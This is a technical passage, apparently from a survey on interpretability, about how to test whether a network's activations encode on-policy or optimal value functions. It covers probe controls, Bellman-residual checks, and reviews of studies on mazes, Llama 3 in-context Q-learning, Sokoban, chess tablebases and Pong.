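If enough states distinguish the candidate value functions, it is worth fitting a separate probe to each candidate and comparing the probes' scores on held-out data. The probes should have the same form and use the same layer, states and range of regularization penalties. Otherwise, the difference in scores could be due to these settings.

The labels for the two value functions also need to be comparably accurate. Dynamic programming gives exact values, but a Monte Carlo estimate of V^π is noisy, and noise lowers the highest R² a probe can reach. V* could therefore score higher than V^π just because its labels are less noisy. Suppose attempts succeed 73% of the time on average, and the true success rate varies between states with a standard deviation of 0.14. If each label is the outcome of one attempt, even a probe that predicted the true rates exactly would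 get an R² of only about 0.10. Averaging 40 attempts per state raises this ceiling to about 0.82.

A partial correlation measures how closely the readout follows one candidate once the linear influence of the other is removed. For readout x, candidate y and rival z, it is:

r(x, y given z) = [r(x, y) − r(x, z) · r(y, z)] / √[(1 − r(x, z)²)(1 − r(y, z)²)]

Suppose the readout correlates at 0.95 with V^π and at 0.93 with V*, and the two value functions correlate at 0.97 with each other. The raw correlations are nearly equal, but the partial correlation, controlling for the other value function, is 0.54 for V^π and 0.11 for V*. This comparison is informative only if the probe was not fitted to either value function on states where the two differ. Also, if the estimates of V^π are noisy, controlling for them removes only part of its influence, which inflates the partial correlation for V*.

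Another useful target is the gap V* − V^π, the return the policy loses through its mistakes. If linear formulas recover both value functions exactly, subtracting them recovers the gap. With a good policy the gap is small, so two probes can each reach an R² of 0.98 even if the activations contain almost no information about the gap. Decoding V* but not the gap is evidence against a linear representation of V^π. If the gap can be decoded too, so can V^π, and the scores can't show whether the network uses V* or V^π.

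A sweep over the discount factor helps to find short-horizon values. The experimenter computes V* and V^π at a range of discount factors, fits a probe to each version and sees which fits held-out data best, as researchers have already done with a trained transformer. A peak for V* at 0.855 could mean either a short horizon or an on-policy value at 0.95 with a 10% failure rate, because risk and discounting are equivalent. To tell which, the experimenter can measure the failure rate and then test another checkpoint. If that one fails on 5% of steps, the peak should be at 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 for an on-policy value, but still at 0.855 for a fixed short horizon. Uneven risk also separates the explanations, because V^π shrinks by a factor of 0.855 per step along the edge of the pit but by 0.95 in the safe corridor, and no single discount factor gives both.

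### Testing the readout against both Bellman equations

An experimenter can also test a readout for internal consistency by substituting its values into the on-policy and optimal Bellman equations and computing the residual of each. The residual is the state's value minus the right-hand side of the equation. In the table, the goal has value 1, the pit has value 0, and γ = 0.95.

| Function in the readout | Value at A | Value at the next square | On-policy residual at A | Optimal residual at A |
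|---|---|---|---|---|
| V^π | 0.731 | 0.855 | 0 | −0.081 |
| V* | 0.903 | 0.950 | 0.090 | 0 |
| V^π with γ = 0.5 | 0.203 | 0.450 | −0.182 | −0.225 |

The short-horizon value fails both equations at γ = 0.95 but exactly satisfies the on-policy equation at γ = 0.5, so the test is worth repeating over a range of discount factors. In the safe corridor, where the policy always takes the best step, the two equations are identical. For V^π at square A, their residuals differ by 0.081, which is the advantage of stepping forward.

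The test is circular if the experimenter fitted the probe to one of the candidate value functions on the same states used for the test. Labels taken from V^π satisfy the on-policy equation by definition, so a probe that fits them well will nearly satisfy it whatever the network computes. The labels must not favor either equation at the states being tested. One way to ensure this is to fit the probe on states where the candidates agree and compute the residuals at states where they differ.

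Unlike a ranking test, this test depends on the readout's scale. A readout of zero everywhere satisfies both equations at every square before the goal, and so does any multiple of a readout that satisfies them. The experimenter therefore has to set the slope and constant so that the readout is 1 at the goal and 0 at the pit.

Readout errors of 0.05 on each square could also hide a difference of 0.08. Averaging signed residuals over many discriminating states reduces the random part of the error. The experimenter has to average residuals over the possible next states before squaring them, because the squared residuals of single observed steps do not average to zero even with a perfect readout. At square A, for example, the exact V^π misses by −0.081 when the agent steps forward and by 0.731 when it slips. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, these errors average to zero, but their squares average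 to 0.059.

### Controls

All these comparisons assume that the probe reads something the network computed. To check this, experimenters can first fit the same probe to the raw input. If the input has a separate entry for each square of a fixed maze, a linear formula can produce any value function from it. Experimenters can therefore credit the network only with how much better the probe does on the network's activations than on the raw input, measured on mazes outside the training set.

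An untrained copy with random weights shows how much of the probe's score comes from the architecture, since a wide layer of random features can be easier to fit than the input. For a pretrained model, the appropriate baseline is the same model before reinforcement learning. Allchin gave the language model Qwen2.5-3B a counting task with seven hidden states. Before any training on the task, a linear probe identified the state with a balanced accuracy (the average over the states) of 0.87, compared with about 0.14 for guessing. An experimenter who compared the trained model only with chance would have wrongly attributed this information to training.

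Shuffling the labels shows how well a probe scores when the labels are unrelated to the hidden states. A complete shuffle is easy to beat because it destroys every pattern, including trivial ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses stricter controls. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into another run of the model (patching) will succeed. Patching succeeds more often from earlier positions in the chain, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the second control. The average margin in AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a success above a failure, was 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

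Shuffling labels within groups can test whether a probe decodes more than V*. In a maze whose only reward is at the goal, squares the same number of steps from the goal have the same V*, but their on-policy values can differ. The experimenter shuffles the V^π labels within each group of such squares. If the probe scores better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, it has decoded something beyond V*, though that could still be just a marker for squares beside a pit. To test whether a probe decodes more than straight-line distance, the experimenter shuffles V* labels among squares at the same straight-line distance from the goal.

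Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure how much a probe can memorise. In their main example, a probe predicts each word's part of speech from 45 tags. The control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same at every occurrence, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the tags. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. Adding a hidden layer raised the scores to 97.3% and 92.8%, which lowered selectivity to 4.5. Cutting that layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

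The equivalent control for values gives every square in every maze a fixed random number drawn from the real labels. It matters most when the same squares appear in both the training and test data, as they do when the data include many attempts at one maze. On entirely new mazes, memorised numbers don't help, so any probe's control score should fall to chance.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are too artificial, because the best solution is a lookup table that guesses the most frequent tag for unknown words. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to a receiver who has the activations. A probe that memorises needs more bits even when its accuracy is high, and the measure doesn't require the careful tuning of probe settings that selectivity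 does.

High selectivity does not show which value function a representation encodes. When V^π and V* correlate at 0.97, a probe for either can be highly selective on features that encode only the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes high selectivity as an indication that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property", which is too strong a claim for value functions.

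A probe's score also depends on whose play generated the states. Allchin tested 153 randomly generated automata and counted an agent as failing if the probe recovered less than half of the possible improvement over guessing the most frequent state. On data from the agents' own play, 106 failed, compared with 112 when the same frozen networks were tested on data from random play. Those 112 included ten whose earlier scores had benefited from the narrow range of situations in their own play. On a counter with five states, recovery dropped from 0.48 to 0.26. The agents had visited at least 93% of the states on average, so the difference came mainly from how often they visited each one.

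These probes predicted the hidden state rather than a value, but the same point applies to value probes. A competent policy rarely enters the states where it errs, so V^π and V* differ even less in its own data than across the whole task. Random play reaches more of the states where they differ. The V^π labels must still come from running the trained policy from those states, because the random player's returns would give the value of random play.

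Before concluding from a negative result that a policy network lacks V^π, an experimenter should also check that the same architecture can learn V^π from labels. Allchin ran a similar control by training the reward-trained agents' recurrent architecture with direct supervision to predict the hidden state. It reached an accuracy of 1.00, so the agents could not have failed because the network was too small to hold the state.

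### Searching for a value without labels

In notes that a co-author posted in the comments, Robert Klassert of the Pong project sketched a method meant to rely less on labels. It starts from a near-optimal policy and several noisy copies of it. Each policy gets its own linear readout from the policy network's activations, squashed to between −1 and 1. The method then fits the readouts to minimise some combination of four terms.

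Two of the terms use the true rewards. One penalises violations of the on-policy Bellman equation, and the other penalises differences between the readout and the return that actually followed. A third term rewards variance, so that the readout doesn't collapse to a constant. The last requires the policy's readout v to be at least as high as the readout vᵢ of each noisy copy:

(v(s) − vᵢ(s) − σᵢ(s)²)²

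The slack σᵢ is learned. Its square can't be negative, so the term reaches zero only where v(s) ≥ vᵢ(s). The term needs no reward labels.

A reader of Dumas and colleagues replied that using the true reward in the loss was "cheating". Both reward terms train the probe toward V^π for the reward the experimenter supplies. If the network tracked the value of a proxy reward, such as reaching the top right corner, the probe could still fit the intended value, provided the features allowed it. The reader suggested learning from how a feature affects behaviour, but added that it is hard to separate what happens from what the agent "thought" would happen. For example, a policy may approach a pit because avoiding it has no value under the policy's reward, or because the policy's estimate of the risk is wrong.

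Without the reward terms, the remaining constraints are very weak, because any direction in the activations can satisfy the inequality if each noisy copy uses the same direction with a lower constant and the slack absorbs the difference. The variance term then favours whichever direction varies most, which may not represent a value. In the Pong experiment, which used a different unsupervised loss, the probe detected which side the ball was on.

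Assuming a near-optimal policy also makes V^π and V* harder to tell apart, because the two functions are then nearly equal. With a weaker policy, the noisy copy's value can be higher than the policy's own, which violates the inequality. For example, if the agent always takes the wrong turn at a junction, occasional random moves improve its return there. A loss that enforces the inequality would then be wrong at a state where V^π and V* differ most.

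## Gridworlds, mazes and control problems where the optimal value is known

In a small maze or a simple control problem, a computer can calculate the optimal value of every state exactly, so noisy labels can't explain a poor fit. Three studies have compared a network's activations with computed optimal values, or with the estimates of an algorithm that learns them, and all three found some match. None computed the on-policy value of the network under study, so they are better evidence on whether V* is present than on whether V* or V^π fits better. Luo and colleagues also use a grid with exact distances, but mainly to test whether a language model acts on what a probe can decode.

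### A transformer that learns from optimal actions

Fang and Rajan trained a three-layer transformer to act in mazes it had never seen. The network receives a record of someone exploring the maze, followed by the agent's current square, called the query, and outputs an action. The record is a list of transitions, each giving a square, the action taken there, the next square and the reward. The training labels are the optimal actions and there is no critic, so any value function in the network's layers would be a by-product.

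The first mazes are open 5×5 grids with a reward on one square. The agent can move in four directions or stay. The network receives each square as a vector of ten numbers, and these vectors are new in every maze, so it can't memorise them. The second mazes are binary trees with seven layers and at most 127 nodes, with the reward at one of the leaves. The agent can move to the parent, left child or right child, or stay. The training trees have missing branches, while the test tree is complete.

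The network learned new mazes quickly. In the grid, its return was close to the maximum once the record contained a single visit to the reward. When the explorer had reached the reward by a roundabout route, the network took the shortest route in over 60% of test runs, while 2% would be expected from random moves. These shortest routes often went through squares that weren't in the record.

To look for a value function, Fang and Rajan fitted linear probes to the query's activations in 540 mazes and tested them on 60 others. The target was V* = γ^d, where d is the smallest number of moves to the reward, and they repeated the fit for a range of discount factors γ. In the grid, the average error was lowest at γ = 0.4, but they note that this value would be of little use to the agent because it falls to 0.06 only three steps from the reward. At γ = 0.8, the error in the last layer was 0.04. Guessing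 the same number for every square would give an error of about 0.15, so the probe picked up information about V*.

Fang and Rajan then fitted a probe to a second target, γ raised to the straight-line distance, and got a lower error than for V*. The agent can't move diagonally, so straight-line distance doesn't correspond to the number of moves it needs. They conclude that the network represents the geometry of the grid rather than a value function over its actions.

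If the layer contained only the straight-line version of V*, we would expect a probe error of about 0.04. Across all pairs of squares and goals in a 5×5 grid with γ = 0.8, V* and the straight-line version have a correlation of 0.98, and the best linear prediction of V* from the straight-line version is off by 0.036 on average.

The comparison between the two errors is less convincing because the straight-line target's values are less spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.161 compared with 0.192 for V*. If both probes had the same R², the straight-line probe's error would therefore be about 16% lower. Comparing R² would remove this advantage. A ranking test on squares that the two distances put in opposite orders would be better still.

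### Steering by angle in the grid

Other probes could decode the agent's position to within one square by the second layer, as well as the angle from the agent to the goal. Fang and Rajan also blocked the query's access to individual parts of the record, one layer at a time. Blocking entries near the agent or the goal in the second layer made the output worse, but doing so in the first or third did not. They propose that the network first joins the recorded transitions into a map, then works out the angle to the goal and moves in that direction. The map's structure was almost the same when they deleted every reward from the record.

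In an open grid this strategy is enough to act optimally, since any move that brings the agent closer to the goal's row or column lies on a shortest path. But position and angle alone can't explain why V* was decodable. Rotating the whole grid by 180 degrees, including the goal, leaves the number of steps to the goal unchanged but flips the sign of the coordinates (measured from the centre) and of the sine and cosine of the angle. A weighted sum of these features also flips sign while V* stays the same, so with goals spread evenly over the grid, the best linear fit to V* would be a constant. The layer must therefore also contain something that varies with distance, perhaps the similarity between the representations of the current square and the goal. Such a distance feature would agree with Fang and Rajan's conclusion, though their proposed strategy doesn't need one.

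### Tagging the path in the tree

In the tree, the probe for V* did much worse. Its error increased with γ, and at γ = 0.8 the squared correlation between predictions and true values was at most 0.53. At γ = 0.4 the fit was good, but only nodes within one or two steps of the reward had values clearly above zero.

The error would rise with γ even for a probe that had learned nothing. At γ = 0.4, only four of the 127 nodes in the full tree are worth more than 0.1, so a probe that always outputs zero would have an average error of 0.016. At γ = 0.8, the best constant guess has an error of 0.081. The low error at γ = 0.4 is therefore not evidence of a short-horizon value.

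An on-policy value at γ = 0.8 is also an unlikely explanation for a good fit at 0.4. A mistake in the tree costs time but doesn't end the episode. Suppose the agent takes the right step with probability 1 − ε and otherwise stays where it is. Its value then shrinks with each step of distance by a factor of:

γ(1 − ε) / (1 − γε)

For this factor to be 0.4 when γ = 0.8, the agent would have to stand still on five out of every six steps, which is far too often for an agent that solves these mazes quickly.

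Fang and Rajan found a simpler strategy. Only the six nodes on the path from the root to the reward require a move to the left or right child. At almost every other node in the full tree, the correct move is to the parent, which the network does by default. Before the query arrives, the network marks the transitions in its record that lie on this path. At decision time, it looks for a marked transition involving the current node and, if there is one, takes the left or right move stored with it.

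Both the mark and the action that would reverse each transition could be decoded from the record's activations. The output didn't change when the last layer could read only the entries about the current node, or only those that were also on the marked path, in either direction. It got worse when only unmarked entries were available. The mark first became accurate near the reward and far away from it, then in later layers at the distances in between, as if the network were linking up the path piece by piece.

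This mark could account for much of what the value probe found. If every node counts equally, whether a node is on the path between the root and the reward explains 44% of the variance in V* at γ = 0.8, not far below 53%. But the mark and V* rank some nodes differently. The leaf next to the reward is two steps away from it and has an optimal value of 0.64, while the root is six steps away and has an optimal value of only 0.26. A probe that reads the mark would still rank the root higher, because the root is on the path and the leaf isn't.

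### Do the maze results rule out a value function?

The probe results for the tree are good evidence that the query's activations contain no accurate linear representation of V* across the whole maze, but the other evidence is weaker than it looks.

Fang and Rajan showed that the network can choose correctly without reading the part of the record that covers the squares between the agent and the goal. This is evidence against step-by-step planning at the moment of decision, but not against a value function, which stores the result of looking ahead so that the agent needn't do it again. The network stores results in its record before the query arrives, and it could store a value there too. Fang and Rajan mention the value function as an example of what could be decoded from the record, but in the main text they discuss only the variables that decoded well, and value isn't among them.

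They also trained two Q-learning agents on the same records, and both did worse than the network. In the tree, the simpler, tabular agent fell behind mainly when it started from nodes that the explorer had visited only after the last reward. Q-learning passes value backward along recorded steps, so no value reaches those nodes. The network had learned that steps can be reversed. This rules out ordinary Q-learning on the raw record as the network's method, but the network could still compute a value from a map that includes the reversed steps.

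Nobody computed V^π, the value of the network's own policy, although it would have been easy in mazes this small. In the grid the network takes its highest-scoring action, so V^π equals the optimal value V* wherever it finds the shortest path. But it sometimes fails, and on squares from which it walks in circles, V^π is 0 while V* is positive. Comparing the readout with both values on those squares would have shown which one it follows.

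Adding walls would help separate straight-line distance from optimal value. If a wall stands between the agent and the goal, the angle to the goal points into the wall and the straight-line distance is short, but the optimal value is low because the path around the wall is long. In an open grid, the shortest path is at most 1.41 times the straight-line distance, but with walls the experimenter can make that ratio as large as they like.

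### A language model compared with Q-learning

A network can also learn a task from its prompt, with no change to its weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Llama 3 70B three small tasks in text form. They compared its activations with the internal variables of a Q-learning agent that received the same experience.

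Q-learning improves its estimates by means of an error signal, the temporal difference error:

δ = r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)

This error is Q-learning's target minus its current estimate, and the agent moves Q(s, a) slightly in the direction of the error. Demircan and colleagues looked for the error and the action values in the model's 80 blocks of layers. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of every block rather than fitting probes. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector from a few active features out of a large set, in the hope that each feature represents one thing. They then looked for the features that had the highest correlations with the error and the action values.

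In the first task, the model chooses Left or Right to enter one of two states, for no reward, and then chooses Left or Right again for a reward. It played 30 such episodes in each of 100 runs, with random moves in the first seven. It scored well above chance and often found the best policy. Q-learning predicted its choices better than the alternatives did. The negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 2,729 for Q-learning, 2,864 for a short-sighted version with γ = 0, and 5,745 for a rule that repeats frequent past choices, which is worse than chance.

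One feature in block 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal difference error. Setting it to zero before each choice lowered the model's returns and made its behaviour less like Q-learning. Setting that block's least correlated feature to zero did not make the behaviour less like Q-learning. When Demircan and colleagues multiplied the error-correlated feature by −10, the features in later blocks became less correlated with the action values and the error.

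In the second task, the model reads the moves of a Q-learning agent in a 5×5 grid and predicts what the agent will do next. Entering the goal gives +1 and every other step gives −1. The model predicted the moves better with the real rewards in the prompt than with random ones. Its features correlated more strongly with the agent's action values than with short-sighted values or the values of an agent trained on the random rewards. Switching off four features that each had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the error made the predictions clearly worse.

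A reviewer suggested that the model might just copy the actions from the best episode so far. This look-up strategy made almost the same predictions as the model in the 5×5 grid, because the agent always started in the same place. Demircan and colleagues therefore added a 7×7 grid with random starting squares, where the look-up strategy stayed near chance while the model still learned to predict the agent. The model's features again correlated more with Q-values than with look-up values.

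These comparisons are strong evidence that the model tracks delayed reward, but they don't show that it tracks optimal value, because they included no on-policy learner. The obvious choice is SARSA, whose update uses the value of the action actually taken next instead of the maximum value over actions.

The two-choice task could distinguish Q-learning from SARSA. Suppose one second-stage state offers rewards of 9 and 0, the other offers 6 and 5, and γ = 0.99 as in the study. Q-learning would learn to value entering the first state at 8.9 and the second at 5.9. If the second choice is still random, SARSA would value them at 4.5 and 5.4 on average, which reverses the order. The two learners' errors differ only at the first choice, because the second choice ends the episode and there is no next action to value. A feature that correlates at 0.58 with one learner's error over all choices could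 therefore correlate about as well with the other's.

The grid is less suitable for this because the Q-learning agent stops exploring after 15 episodes. From then on it always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so the value of the next action is the maximum and the two errors are the same. The values also belong to the agent in the text. The language model only predicts, so a representation of those values would be part of a model of another agent's behaviour.

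Even a feature that matched Q-learning's estimates perfectly wouldn't match V* throughout a run, because those estimates approach the optimal values only with enough experience. Early on, they may be far from the values of any policy. The correlations are also inflated because they come from the best of 16,384 features in each block. The same selection applies to the rival variables, so comparisons between variables are more reliable than the absolute figures.

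The third task does involve an on-policy quantity, but no reward. The model reads a random walk through a graph of 15 words arranged in three communities and predicts the next word. Demircan and colleagues compared its features with the successor representation, which records, for each pair of states, how often a walk starting from the first is expected to visit the second, with later visits discounted. The best features had an average correlation of 0.62 with this representation and 0.49 with a simple table of transition probabilities. The correlations with the corresponding error signals were 0.60 and 0.18. Switching off one feature lowered prediction accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%, where the highest possible accuracy is 25%.

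The successor representation depends on the policy, and multiplying it by the rewards of the states gives V^π:

V^π(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

Here M(s, s′) is the discounted number of visits to s′ starting from s, and R(s′) is the reward in s′. A model that can build M has most of what it needs to compute an on-policy value. But the policy here is the random walk in the prompt, and the experiment doesn't show that the model uses anything similar to make its own choices in the other tasks.

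Demircan and colleagues repeated most of the analyses with Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. Both did worse at the two-choice task, but the correlations were similar.

### Decoding the gradient of the optimal value

Leeftink and colleagues tested their theory that a recurrent policy's memory contains the co-state, the gradient of V*. The test system is the FitzHugh–Nagumo oscillator, which has a voltage v and a second variable w:

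dv/dt = v − v³/3 − w + u

dw/dt = v

If left alone, the system cycles forever. The agent has to bring both variables to zero using a control input u between −1 and 1. It is penalized for distance from zero and for control effort. It observes only v and has to infer w from the past.

They first computed 500 optimal trajectories numerically, along with the co-state at every moment. They then trained policies with PPO, using six types of recurrent network and ten random seeds for each. The critic had its own parameters, so training it didn't directly change the policy's memory. They ran each policy from the same starting points as the optimal trajectories and fitted a linear probe to predict the optimal co-state from the policy's 64 memory units. They fitted the probe on 80% of the trajectories and tested it on the rest.

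The probe's R² means little without a baseline, because the co-state depends on the state, and a probe could predict much of it from a memory that tracks only v and w. Leeftink and colleagues therefore fitted a linear formula from the true state to the co-state. Its R² was 0.870 on the optimal trajectories, which is the ceiling for a memory that contains only the state. They recomputed this ceiling for the states each policy visited, and the "above ceiling" columns in the table use the recomputed values.

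| Network | R² for the co-state, reward only | Above ceiling | R² for the state, reward only | R² for the co-state, with co-state loss | Above ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.727 | −0.140 | 0.810 | 0.932 | +0.066 |
| GRU | 0.870 | +0.003 | 0.929 | 0.950 | +0.088 |
| minGRU | 0.885 | +0.024 | 0.960 | 0.915 | +0.055 |
| minLSTM | 0.864 | +0.003 | 0.953 | 0.920 | +0.060 |
| LRU | 0.865 | +0.008 | 0.947 | 0.867 | +0.033 |
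| S6 | 0.909 | +0.049 | 0.959 | 0.920 | +0.060 |

With training on reward alone, only S6, a state-space model, was more than two standard deviations above the ceiling. It exceeded the ceiling by 0.049, about a third of the variance that a linear formula from the state leaves unexplained. Four of the six types (minGRU, minLSTM, LRU and S6) have the update rule that the theory requires, but three of these did no better than state tracking. Without the ceiling for comparison, an R² of 0.87 would have looked like strong support for the theory.

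Even the S6 result may have a simpler explanation. The ceiling applies to a linear formula from v and w, so a memory that also contains a nonlinear function of the state, such as v³, could exceed it without computing any gradient of value. Acting well could also be enough to exceed it. Given the control penalty in this task, the best input is −10 times the voltage part of the co-state, as long as this lies between −1 and 1. The policy's output is a linear function of its memory, so in that range a policy that acts optimally makes part of the co-state linearly decodable by definition. When the co-state is larger, the input stays at its limit and the size can't be recovered from it. A formula that uses both the state and the action would give a stricter ceiling.

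The last two columns show policies trained with an additional loss, which pushes a linear readout of the memory toward the gradient of the critic's estimate. With this loss, every type except LRU scored clearly above the ceiling. The GRU exceeded it by the most, although it doesn't have the required update rule. Leeftink and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters more than the architecture.

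However, the critic estimates V^π, so this loss trains the memory toward the gradient of V^π. The loss also made the gradient of V* easier to decode, which shows how closely the two gradients agree in this task. The probes' only targets were the optimal co-state and the optimal state. An on-policy comparison would have required estimating how each policy's own cost changes when v or w changes slightly. This can be done in a simulator by restarting the policy from nearby states with the same memory.

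### Sokoban

Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, is much larger, but solvers can still find the shortest solution to many levels. The network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* has three recurrent layers that run three times per move. Its policy and critic share all layers except the last. The reward is −0.1 for each step, 1 for each box placed on a target and 10 for finishing the level.

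The value probe in that study was trained to predict the critic's output, so it provides little evidence about V*. The researchers were looking for a separate value for each plan the network might be comparing, and they didn't find one. They conclude with low confidence that the network doesn't choose among complete plans by their predicted value. It could still be searching with some other measure of how good a plan is.

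The plan was easier to find. A linear probe for the direction in which each box will move reached an F1 score of 86.4% (a measure that combines missed and false predictions). Editing the activations along the probe's directions changed the box's movement as intended in 49% of cases, or 82.5% if an edit counts as successful when at least one of the three alternative directions works. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports similar probes and interventions on related Sokoban networks, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces planning to the network's convolutional kernels, the small filters that pass information between neighbouring squares. These studies concern where the agent and the boxes will go. Such a plan contains most of the information needed to compute V^π, since an experimenter can follow it and add up the rewards,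 but the network may not do this.

Sokoban would be a good environment for distinguishing V^π from V*. The network solved 99.3% of the easier test levels but only 76.6% of the medium ones, so it fails on many solvable levels. Without discounting, solving a level in 30 steps gives a return of 11, whereas getting stuck with three boxes placed gives −9 by the 120-step limit. The researchers had already used a solver to find the shortest solutions, which could be used to compute a close approximation of V*.

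The network's memory allows an even sharper test. If the network receives the first image six extra times before it may move, it solves 4.7% more levels. The extra steps raise V^π because the network is more likely to succeed, but V* stays the same because the board has not changed. On levels that the network solves only with the extra steps, a probe that reads V^π should therefore give a higher value after them, and a probe that reads V* should not change. A probe for either target could also become more accurate because the represented plan improves during these steps. Levels that the network fails with or without the extra steps would show how much of the change comes from the improved plan.

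### What the studies compared

The table shows which candidates each study tested. A "no" means the study didn't test the candidate, so its results are not evidence against that candidate.

| Study | Optimal value | On-policy value | Short-horizon value | Proxy reward | Distance or other simpler feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and Rajan, grid | Yes, exact | No | Optimal version only | No | Straight-line distance |
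| Fang and Rajan, tree | Yes, exact | No | Optimal version only | No | Path mark, not compared with value |
| Demircan and colleagues, reward tasks | Q-learning's running estimates | No | Only γ = 0 | Random rewards as a control | Repeating or copying past actions |
| Demircan and colleagues, graph | No reward in the task | Successor representation of the random walk | No | No | Transition probabilities |
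| Leeftink and colleagues | Its gradient, computed numerically | No | No | No | The state itself |
| *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* | No | The critic's estimate only | No | No | Number of squares still to visit |

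## Games: perfect-play value against expected score

In a two-player game the result also depends on the opponent, so the definition of each value function must specify how the opponent plays. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) defines the optimal value V* as the result when both sides play perfectly. The on-policy value V^π is the expected score against the opponents the agent meets. For a network that learns from self-play, the opponent is a copy of itself.

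Take a theoretically drawn chess ending in which the network plays both sides, wins with White in 60% of games and draws the rest. With a win worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the perfect-play value for White is 0 and the expected score is 0.6. Game programs usually measure value from the viewpoint of the side to move, so the sign flips whenever the turn passes. With no discounting, and a reward only at the end, the two Bellman equations become:

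V*(s) = maxₐ [−V*(s′)]

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · [−V^π(s′)]

Suppose White's move leads to a position where Black has one move that draws and one that loses, and the network plays the drawing move 40% of the time. For Black, this position is worth max(0, −1) = 0 under perfect play and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.6 under the network's own play. Flipping the sign gives White's values, 0 and 0.6.

Unlike in a maze, V^π can exceed V* in a game, because the opponent also makes mistakes. The two values can therefore rank positions in opposite orders, and such positions help show which value a probe reads. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0, and the network wins a theoretically won ending only half the time and otherwise draws. If its expected score in a theoretically drawn ending is 0.6, V* ranks the won ending higher (1 to 0), but V^π ranks it lower (0.5 to 0.6).

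The expected score depends on the opponent. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) therefore uses three probe targets: a policy's payoff against a random player, its payoff against one particular policy, and the best score any counter-strategy can achieve against it. In the drawn ending, White can average at most 0 against a perfect defender but might average close to 1 against a random one.

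A readout of 0.6 could also be an uncertain estimate of V*. If 60% of the endings that look like this one are won and the rest are drawn, the best estimate for a network that can't distinguish them is 0.6. To check this, one could collect many theoretically drawn endings, where V* is always 0, and test whether the readout follows the results of self-play. This test is imperfect because drawn endings that look winning are probably also harder to defend.

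### Solved games, tablebases and engines

The most reliable labels come from games that computers have solved completely. The standard method, backward induction, starts from finished games and works back, giving each position the best result its mover can force. In Connect Four, the first player wins with perfect play. Hex has no draws, so a solver can label every position on a small board as won or lost. These games would suit a comparison of V^π with V*, but most of the probing work is on chess.

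*Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) checked AlphaZero, which learns board games from self-play using one network with a policy head and a value head, on every legal tic-tac-toe position. The trained networks could play optimally, yet the value head sometimes predicted a loss where the policy head picked a winning move. A player who makes the winning move also has a high expected score, so these predictions are wrong as estimates of either optimal or on-policy value. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) also compares AlphaZero-style networks with exact solutions, including for Chomp, and warns that superhuman play is not the same as perfect play.

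Chess remains unsolved, but endgame tablebases give the perfect-play result of every position with few pieces. revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* announced free tables for up to seven pieces on the chess site Lichess. The tables are exact but slow to process in bulk. Haque (2021) estimated that extracting a single five-piece ending would take 82 days of processor time, and sampled 1% of it instead. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) computes its own tables for two chess endings, so that they share no code or data with the network under test. A tablebase contains only V*, so getting V^π requires playing games from the same positions.

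Strong engines can score any position, but, as *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) points out, they mostly can't guarantee the quality of their moves. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a drawn position that the engine Stockfish scored at +7 after searching 11 billion positions. Its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves, and +3 corresponds to a winning chance of over 99%. The paper's own network found the only drawing move and estimated a 2.2% chance of a win, 76.3% of a draw and 21.5% of a loss. A probe fitted to Stockfish's scores would have learned from a wrong label for this position.

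### The Pong experiment

Dumas and colleagues trained agents with PPO to play Pong against each other. They mostly studied an agent with separate policy and critic networks, so the critic's training couldn't put value information into the policy's layers.

The first attempt to find value used a version of Contrast-Consistent Search, which needs no labels. This method looks for a feature that takes opposite values on paired inputs, such as the same question answered "yes" and "no". In Pong, the pair is one moment of play from each player's viewpoint. One player's gain is the other's loss, so if the first player's value is 0.3, the second's must be −0.3. The consistency loss penalises the readout when the two values don't sum to zero. A readout of zero everywhere would avoid this penalty, so a second term discourages values of zero.

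The probe found value-like directions in the critic's late layers. In the critic's early layers and in the policy network, it instead found which side the ball was on and which side the ball was approaching.

The loss makes this failure likely. If the ball's side is coded as 1 for one player and −1 for the other, the two numbers sum to zero and both are far from zero. The true value does worse on the second term, which penalizes values near zero, because both players' values are close to zero in an even rally. The critic's estimates stayed mostly near zero until the ball had passed the agent. Changing the weight of the second term didn't help much.

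This loss also could not have distinguished V^π from V*, because the two players' perfect-play values sum to zero, and so do the expected scores of any fixed pair of players.

Dumas and colleagues then trained supervised probes on each layer to predict the critic's outputs, and these did recover value from the policy network. A linear function of the network's features can therefore approximate the critic's estimate of V^π. But the labels include the critic's errors, and the researchers did not compare the probes with true returns or measure how closely the probes matched the critic. Because the critic reacted mainly once the ball had passed, a probe that only detected a missed ball might match much of the critic's output.

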